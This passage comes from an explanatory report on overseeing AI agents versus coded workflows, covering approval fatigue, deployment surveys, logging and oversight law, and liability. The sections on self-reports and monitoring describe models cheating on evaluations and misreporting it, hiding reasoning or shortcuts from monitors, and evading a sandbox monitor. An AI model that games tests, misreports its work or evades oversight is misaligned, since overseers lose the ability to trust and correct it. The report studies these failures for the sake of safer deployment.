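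- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasoning and its summary of changes for anything odd. This can reveal a missing file, but if the summary leaves out a change, the reader may not look for it.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he or she hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and had more confidence when they agreed, although agents often make the same mistakes.

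Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that work too fast for complete review. That seems fair, since a developer who checked everything would lose much of the time the agent had saved. But the study recorded what people said they did, so it can't show how many mistakes the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and their tasks were mostly small. The study also had no comparison group of people overseeing workflows, so it doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from having a model in control.

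### Approvals that become routine

A company can require a person to approve each important action. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Some developers turn these checks off so they can leave a large task running without stopping to approve each step.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why people are poorly suited to this kind of work. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* was about operators in industrial plants and other automated systems. Designers automate a process because they consider people slow or unreliable, and then ask a person to check that the automation works. Bainbridge identified three problems with this:

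1. People can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, so they tend to miss rare faults.
2. Operators lose skills that they don't practise, yet they have to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which is when they need the most skill.
3. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person, or takes more factors into account, the person can't check each decision as the computer makes it.

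The first two problems get worse as the automation improves, because the operator has fewer faults to notice and less practice dealing with them.

Unlike someone watching a display, a person who approves requests has to respond to each one. But if nearly every request is harmless, "yes" is nearly always the right response, whether or not the person has read the request. Suppose an employee approves 200 refunds a day and one in 1,000 is wrong. Checking each one properly takes 30 seconds, so over a five-day week the employee would spend more than eight hours checking and catch one mistake. If that mistake would have cost the shop $35, the checking would cost more than it saved. The employee would have a good reason to stop reading carefully, and might then also miss a mistake that costs $5,000.

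Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites a 93% human approval rate for agents' permission requests. This doesn't prove that people approve requests without reading them, because a careful reviewer would also approve 93% if that share were harmless. To tell the difference, one would need to know which requests were harmful and how many of them people approved.

There is better evidence on how users' habits change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with models that customers use in their own software. New Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts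 working until it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift, as users gain experience, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting only partly support this interpretation. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step personally. An interruption therefore often doesn't mean that someone noticed a dangerous action. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, in which case experience would explain less of the difference.

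Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean worse oversight. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. On complex tasks, the agent also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, although Anthropic notes that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

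Outside Claude Code, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people tend to be less involved in the work that is hardest to check later. Claude made these classifications and couldn't detect reviews done after the agent had finished, so the real figures may be higher.

Anthropic's alternative to constant approval is auto mode, in which a classifier checks each tool call for destructive actions before the call runs. Willison agrees that this is better than having people click "OK" every few steps, but points out that auto mode would still have allowed the destructive action in 11% of cases. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage.

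Workflows can cause the same fatigue. If a refund graph stops at every payment for a manager's approval, the manager will soon approve most of them without much thought, even where a law requires a human decision. But a workflow's requests always come at the same point and concern the same kind of action, while an agent's may concern a payment, then a file, then a command the manager has never seen before. For the workflow, the shop can therefore design one form that shows the delivery date, the price and the customer's photos, and use code to approve the simplest cases.

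### What models report about their own work

When people ask an agent after a run what it did and why, they can use the trace to confirm what it says it did, but not the reasons it gives.

Agents often report even their own actions incompletely. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes a test in which AISI ran five leading models 475 times each. All five cheated in some runs, for example by looking up answers online or getting around network restrictions. When the researchers asked afterwards, the models both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone.

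OpenAI reported a similar weakness when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026. In two of its tests, these models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. A shop would have the same problem if its agent couldn't open the refund policy, but paid the refund anyway and reported success.

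The reasoning that a model writes before it acts, often called its chain of thought, can omit things that influenced its answer, even though the model isn't addressing a user. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers added hints to exam questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen answer A. If the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. A detailed explanation is not necessarily complete, since Claude's reasoning averaged 2,064 tokens when it left the hint out and 1,439 when it mentioned it.

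These are old models, and the test may have been too strict. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Portuguese-language news report, describes later work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them. An explanation can therefore be incomplete without being false. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

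Training can make written reasoning less informative. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that models often stated their plans to cheat in their reasoning, and that a second model could detect the cheating by reading that reasoning. When OpenAI penalized models for writing such plans during training, most of the misbehavior continued, but the models hid their intentions.

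Google later got the same effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who counted shortcuts by reading the reasoning would have thought the penalty worked much better than it did. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

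A model can write a misleading report without a hidden plan. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that the reasoning before a false report often contains nothing suspicious, a typical example being "Let me summarize what I've done." It is unclear whether the model intends to deceive or follows a habit that produces deceptive reports. Either way, a reviewer who looks only for signs of bad intent will miss the false report.

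### Monitoring gets harder

People can't read everything that a busy agent writes, so companies also use models as monitors. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well one can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI has tracked monitorability in pre-release tests of new models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

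One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this could make a complicated decision about a refund in a single call and leave a reviewer only the result to read. This applies to a model call in a workflow as much as to an agent.

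Recent models are better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, but they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it in ordinary use.

In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor examined their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded undetected, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. Even so, the model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

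Showing a monitor a model's reasoning doesn't always help it catch violations. Exame reports a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it read only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. The reasoning may have made the violations seem justified, but OpenAI doesn't explain the result or give the number of records in its published account. AISI also warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. In other experiments, however, monitors that read the reasoning found problems they had missed when they saw only the actions.

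Researchers are also trying to examine a model's internal computations directly. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes an Anthropic tool that translates the numbers in these computations into text. A second part of the tool tries to reconstruct the numbers from the text, which tests how much information the text has kept. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool found signs in more than 5% of cases that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In most of those 10 evaluations, the model almost never mentioned this suspicion. The tool might eventually help explain a decision inside a model call. But its training rewards text that allows an accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that every statement in the text is true.

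### Large programs are hard to understand too

Ordinary code can also be too complicated for the people responsible for it. Banks still run COBOL programs that few of their staff can read, and SaaStr's team didn't know that its development and live apps shared a database. OpenAI considers it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer. A workflow with hundreds of branches may be readable in principle, but if nobody has read it, the shop knows little more about it than it would about an agent.

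Even people who understand each part of a program may not understand how the parts work together. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, give the example of an online shop that marks orders as "active" or "cancelled" and wants to add "expired" for customers who didn't pay in time. One agent changes the shop's server while another changes the software that customers' apps use. If the two agents work from different definitions of "expired", their changes can fail together even if each is correct on its own. Someone also has to decide what happens if a payment arrives after an order has expired. Wang and Liu argue that a company can multiply its agents quickly, but not the attention of the people who make and check such decisions. Their paper proposes a theory and has no data on how people work.

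Models can make up for some of this, because a person can ask them questions. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had an agent trace the path of data through a large set of changes and draw a diagram of it. Another asked the agent why its plan called for two classes (units of code). A conventional program can't answer such questions, and the programmer who wrote it may have left years ago. An agent can also explain old code that nobody at the company understands.

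The answers are most useful if the person can check them. A developer can compare part of the diagram with the code, and what they learn stays true until someone changes the code. Staff can therefore learn a conventional program gradually. An agent may describe the policy on late refunds correctly when an employee asks, then handle the next late refund differently, so what staff learn from one run may not apply to the next.

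### Testing whether people understand

People can believe they understand a system when they don't, so asking them isn't enough. A better test is whether they can predict what it will do. A researcher could stop a recorded run at some point, ask a staff member to predict the next action, and compare the answer with what happened. The test is informative only at points where the system might plausibly do several things. If an agent begins 95% of its runs by looking up the order, someone who always predicts a lookup there will be right 95% of the time without understanding anything else about the agent.

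Anyone who has Google's refund graph could predict that the refund step follows an approval, but they might still have no idea which customers the model will approve. The test should therefore ask people to predict outcomes too. The shop could give its staff 50 old requests and ask which ones the system would pay. If the staff thought the refund program counted 30 days from delivery, they would wrongly predict payment for customers whose parcels had taken three weeks to arrive. The test would then reveal both their misunderstanding and the fault in the program.

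An agent may treat the same request differently each time, so a single run is a poor test of whether someone can predict what it will do. The shop could instead run each request 20 times in a test environment and ask staff to predict how often the agent will pay, ask the customer a question or pass the case on. Someone who predicts 15 payments when there are 14 understands the agent better than someone who is certain it will always pay.

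Staff should also be able to predict the effect of a change, such as a delivery date one day later or a missing photo. This requires knowing which facts matter, whereas remembering similar cases may be enough to predict an ordinary outcome. The AgentStepper debugger mainly helped with finding a faulty step in a trace, which is different from this kind of understanding.

The shop can measure directly whether the people who approve actions notice mistakes. It could add requests it knows are wrong to the normal queue and count how many the reviewers reject. If a reviewer catches 15 out of 20, the estimated rate is 75%, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The shop should also count how many valid refunds the reviewer rejects, since someone who refused everything would catch every planted mistake. The payment tool has to recognise the planted requests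 so that it doesn't pay out when a reviewer approves one.

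## What organisations deploy and what rules require

Companies rarely publish how their AI systems work, so the best evidence on what they use comes from asking the engineers. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents between April and November 2025. Of the 306 valid survey responses, 86 were about systems that already had users, in full operation or in a pilot.

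### Fixed outlines and short runs

In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One system helps doctors get approval from insurers. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. An agent carries out each task by itself but can't change the sequence. Only one team let its agent explore without such an outline, and that agent worked in a sandbox with strict automatic checks on its output.

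Pan and colleagues count a system as a structured workflow if people defined the task sequence, even when an agent chooses its own steps within a task. Many of these 16 cases are therefore probably mixtures of subroutine and controller, like the refund program that hands complicated claims to an agent.

In the survey, 68% of the deployed systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Only 60 people answered this question, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The figure measures how long a system runs alone, though Pan and colleagues treat it as evidence of fixed workflows. A model could choose every step of an eight-step run, and a run of 30 steps without intervention could be entirely controlled by coded rules.

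They attribute this to teams deliberately giving up some capability to get more control. In the survey, 38% chose technical performance, which included reliability, as the main challenge in development, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. Teams that couldn't make an agent reliable enough limited what it could affect. One agent investigates faults in live systems but can only write reports for engineers, who make the changes. Interviewees also said they limited the number of steps because problems were complex, plans varied from run to run and users had to wait.

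Switching to a newer, better model could break a system, because teams had fitted their prompts, tests and surrounding code to the behavior of a particular model. One team kept old models running alongside the new ones for this reason.

The study's first interviewees came from the researchers' professional network, and the survey was shared through social media and through events and an online course connected with the University of California, Berkeley. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Pan and colleagues advise against using their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each design is. The study included only systems that had reached users. Failed projects may have used fixed outlines just as often, so the study can't show that these outlines helped the deployed systems succeed.

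### Deployments in 2026

The teams in the study mentioned models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Evidence on what companies deployed in 2026 is more scattered. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), states that most agent systems in companies combine fixed rules with some autonomy. Microsoft makes a similar claim, but neither gives a count.

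The guide does describe individual companies. At Bank of Singapore, agents read customers' tax and property documents and draft a memo on where their wealth came from. The agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and staff make the final decision. Dayos, a company that sells business automation, uses an agent for its own IT requests and sorts them by how much harm a mistake could do, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step:

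| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Investigate and propose a fix; an engineer has to approve it |
| 10% | Security changes, updates to live software | Nothing |

In the middle group, the agent works in a ReAct loop, so the model chooses its own steps in the investigation. In the first group, the agent follows a simpler routine, proposing a solution and adjusting it until the user agrees. Dayos therefore gives the model more freedom to choose its steps where it has less authority to act. The guide presents these companies as examples of good practice, so they may be more careful than most.

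The ten-step limit probably no longer describes normal use in programming. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* that agents could work autonomously for hours, which would usually take far more than ten steps. Experienced Claude Code users also let the agent run without approvals in over 40% of sessions. Fixed outlines seem to have lasted better in business processes, where people know the steps and a mistake may reach a customer, but some teams have loosened them there too. The AgentX engineers did so when new requirements kept breaking their sequence.

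### Advice from companies that sell the tools

Google, Anthropic and Microsoft all tell developers to combine code and models, but they recommend different starting points:

| Company | Where to start | When to change | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | With code, if the steps are known | Use a model for steps that need judgment | Gemini models and cloud computing |
| Anthropic | With the simplest design, often one model call | Add a workflow or an agent only if results improve | Claude models and a service for running agents |
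| Microsoft | With a simpler pattern, such as one agent with tools | Add a workflow if the order of steps has to be guaranteed | Cloud computing, including access to models |

Google argues that if step B must always follow step A, there is no reason to pay for a model to work this out. It suggests that an agent performing a standard process 100 times might get exactly the right outcome 95 times. This number is an illustration, not a test result.

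Anthropic and Microsoft both advise starting with something simple but mean different things by it. Anthropic means a system in which the model does as little as possible, and says many applications need only a single model call with the right documents and a few examples in the prompt. Microsoft means a system that is easy to set up and debug, so it recommends trying an agent before building a workflow. A shop following Anthropic's advice might start with a model call that sorts messages. A shop following Microsoft's might start with a refund agent and write a workflow after the agent skipped a policy check.

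Microsoft's order makes sense for a tool that searches internal documents, since a developer can build an agent quickly and a bad answer does little harm. It is riskier for refunds, because the first skipped check may cost money. An agent that is easy to set up can be hard to debug, as in the case of the late toaster refund.

All three companies have commercial reasons for their advice. Google's post promotes the workflow feature it recommends, and Microsoft's page is part of the manual for a toolkit that offers both arrangements. Anthropic earns more when customers use more tokens, so its advice to use fewer model calls is somewhat more credible because it goes against the company's immediate interest, although customers whose projects work are also more likely to keep paying. Anthropic bases its guide on work with dozens of teams but doesn't publish a comparison of how their designs performed.

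### Finding out who is responsible

Suppose the shop wrongly refuses a refund and the manager wants to know who is responsible. If code made the decision, a developer can find the line that compares the dates. The program's version history normally records who wrote that line, when it changed and who approved the change. The manager can then ask them why the program counts from purchase instead of delivery.

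An agent's refusal cannot be traced to such a line. Staff have to reconstruct the cause from the log, which records the steps but not the reasons, as with the toaster refund. The cause might be an ambiguous policy, a badly worded tool description or an update to the model, so it may remain unclear who should answer for the refusal. IMDA acknowledges that accountability is harder to fulfil when an agent's actions arise from its interactions rather than from fixed logic.

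A program that a model wrote in advance falls between these cases. The rule is written down, but perhaps nobody at the shop decided on it. If the shop requires a named person to approve such programs, that person is responsible for the rule, even without having read it carefully.

A company can also assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. PwC Singapore did this for three agents that draft sections of internal reports, mostly in a fixed order. One person is accountable for whether the use is appropriate, and a risk team advises on controls. The developers are responsible for the prompts, tools and choice of model, and they monitor changes to the model. Staff must check a draft before using it. This works even when nobody can explain a sentence in a draft, because each person is responsible for part of the process rather than for the model's individual choices.

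### Air Canada's chatbot

A customer doesn't need to know which part of a system failed. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said they couldn't apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

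In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all information on the site, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

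The decision doesn't depend on how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about this. The chatbot may well have followed a script, since the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The lawyer Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes the ruling as a small step beyond earlier law on companies' liability for pre-programmed tools.

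Control flow could still matter in a similar case. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires the customer to show, among other things, that the company didn't take reasonable care to make its statements accurate. A company that copies its refund policy directly from a database might find it easier to prove such care than one that lets a model paraphrase the policy. The tribunal didn't consider this question because Air Canada didn't explain why customers should have trusted the page over the chatbot.

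Other courts don't have to follow the ruling. Air Canada also didn't supply the part of its contract that it relied on, so a company with better evidence might win. The case concerned a false statement, not an action the software took.

Even so, it points to a gap in the limits a shop might put on an agent. A payment tool can block a refund after 30 days, but if the agent has already told the customer that the shop will pay, the customer may have a claim based on that promise. The shop therefore has to control what the agent can promise as well as what it can pay, for example by having code insert the decision and the deadline into each letter.

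### The EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

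Neither article applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both, along with most other duties for high-risk systems. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems with the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and assessing borrowers' ability to repay loans. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

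Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. A bank that uses a model to assess people's creditworthiness has to meet the same requirements whether code or the model chooses the steps. Ordinary refunds for kettles aren't on the list of high-risk uses, so a refund agent wouldn't be high-risk even if it controlled the whole process.

Control can still matter in two places. Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, context and level of autonomy, so an agent may need closer supervision than a workflow that does the same job. The Act also exempts some systems with a listed use if they perform only a narrow procedural task and don't pose a significant risk. One of its examples is turning unstructured data into structured data, a typical job for a model used as a subroutine. A benefits office could probably rely on this exemption for a model that only sorts letters by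 subject, but not for one that decides who is eligible. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. It depends on how much the model contributes to the decision, which often, but not always, corresponds to how much it controls the steps.

Switching between a workflow and an agent could also matter for older systems. Systems in use before the new dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. If a bank introduces a credit-assessment workflow in early 2027 and replaces it with an agent in 2028, the replacement might well count as a significant change. The amending regulation lists "Agentic AI" among the codes that specify which kinds of system an assessment body may examine, but the code doesn't add any duties for agents.

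### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its framework for agentic AI in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government's announcement, describes it as the first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA published a revised version in May, after more than 60 companies commented, and updated it again in June.

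Unlike the EU's list of uses, this framework explicitly covers who controls the steps. It separates an agent's action-space (which systems it can reach and what it can do there) from its autonomy (how far it can decide how to pursue a goal). One of its risk factors is whether the agent can define the entire workflow or must follow a set procedure. More autonomy makes an agent's behavior less predictable, so mistakes are more likely. The consequences of a mistake depend on other factors, such as whether the agent can change data and whether the change is reversible. IMDA adds that some tasks suit deterministic workflows better than agents.

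The framework's example of low autonomy is an agent instructed to follow a standard procedure. By the run-time test, the model would still be the controller, because nothing in the code makes it follow those instructions. Elsewhere, the framework recommends that companies enforce limits through access controls where possible instead of relying on prompts. Its guidance on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" an approval rule that exists only in its prompt. A shop that rates its agent as low-risk because the prompt contains a procedure would therefore still need to add access controls where possible to follow the framework's advice.

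### US work on agent standards

NIST's work is also mostly voluntary. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative, begun in February 2026, supports industry-developed standards, open-source protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on agent security and identity. An agent's identity lets other systems recognise it and determine what it may do.

In October, NIST published ten principles for managing AI agents' identities in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that, under these principles, each agent should have its own identity that people can trace to whoever started the agent. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. The system should keep a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't alter, and involve a person when the stakes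 are higher.

Another principle is to separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. An identity that allows refunds of up to $100 would block a $5,000 request from either an agent or a workflow, as would a limit inside the shop's payment tool. The principles exist because agents act on their own and often share credentials with people. How strictly to apply them depends on the risk of the transactions, the environment, and the data and tools the agent can reach. NIST acknowledges that current technology can't fully meet all ten, and a practical guide is still to come.

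NIST also plans guidance for when agents cause harm. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST will revise its general guide to security incidents and examine what companies should log so that they can investigate AI failures. Much of the work on logging would be useful for any system that includes a model, not only agents. A separate document would give voluntary principles for highly capable agents that act outside their assigned task during training or testing, as Claude did on real websites.

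### The case against full autonomy

None of these rules bans an arrangement merely because a model controls the steps. The 2025 paper by Mitchell and colleagues, which contains the five-level scale of control described earlier, argues that nobody should build systems at the top level. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At each level, people hand over more decisions to the system.
2. As they do so, the model's errors turn into actions. A reader can reject a false sentence, but a wrong payment has already gone out.
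3. The benefits of autonomy, such as speed and flexibility, grow with the level, but so do the risks to people's safety, privacy and security.
4. At the top level, the system can write and run code beyond the limits that people have set, so nobody can tell how much harm it might do or be sure of stopping it.
5. Systems that leave some control with people have a better balance of benefits and risks, so developers should build those instead.

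They support this with an incident from 1980, when US computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Military staff began preparing for war, but people checked the warning against other systems and found it was false. If a computer had controlled the response, people might not have checked in time.

The best reply is that the danger depends more on what a system can affect than on who chooses its steps. An agent that writes and runs its own code can do very little harm in a sandbox with no network access and only a copy of the data. A simple program with access to every customer's account can do a great deal of harm, even though a developer wrote every line. Giving the model more control can also prevent a mistake, as when the agent asked staff about the free replacement kettle. Unlike a single scale of autonomy, IMDA's separation of action-space from autonomy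 allows for such cases.

Mitchell and colleagues could answer that an agent in a sandbox isn't fully autonomous by their definition, because people set the sandbox as a limit. That is fair, but it narrows their claim to systems without enforced limits, and the claim then gives no reason to forbid a company from letting a model choose every step within firm limits. Their case would also depend on how well limits hold, and limits sometimes fail, as Claude's use of link shorteners showed. If a system could cause deaths, even a small chance that its limits will fail is a strong reason to keep it from acting alone.

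Their alternative also needs people who can detect a mistake. In 1980, the staff had independent radar and satellite data and a strong reason to doubt the warning. An employee who approves 200 refunds a day may see only the agent's own summary. Requiring that employee's approval would formally lower the system's level of autonomy, but it would make the system safer only if the employee had the order records and enough time to check them.
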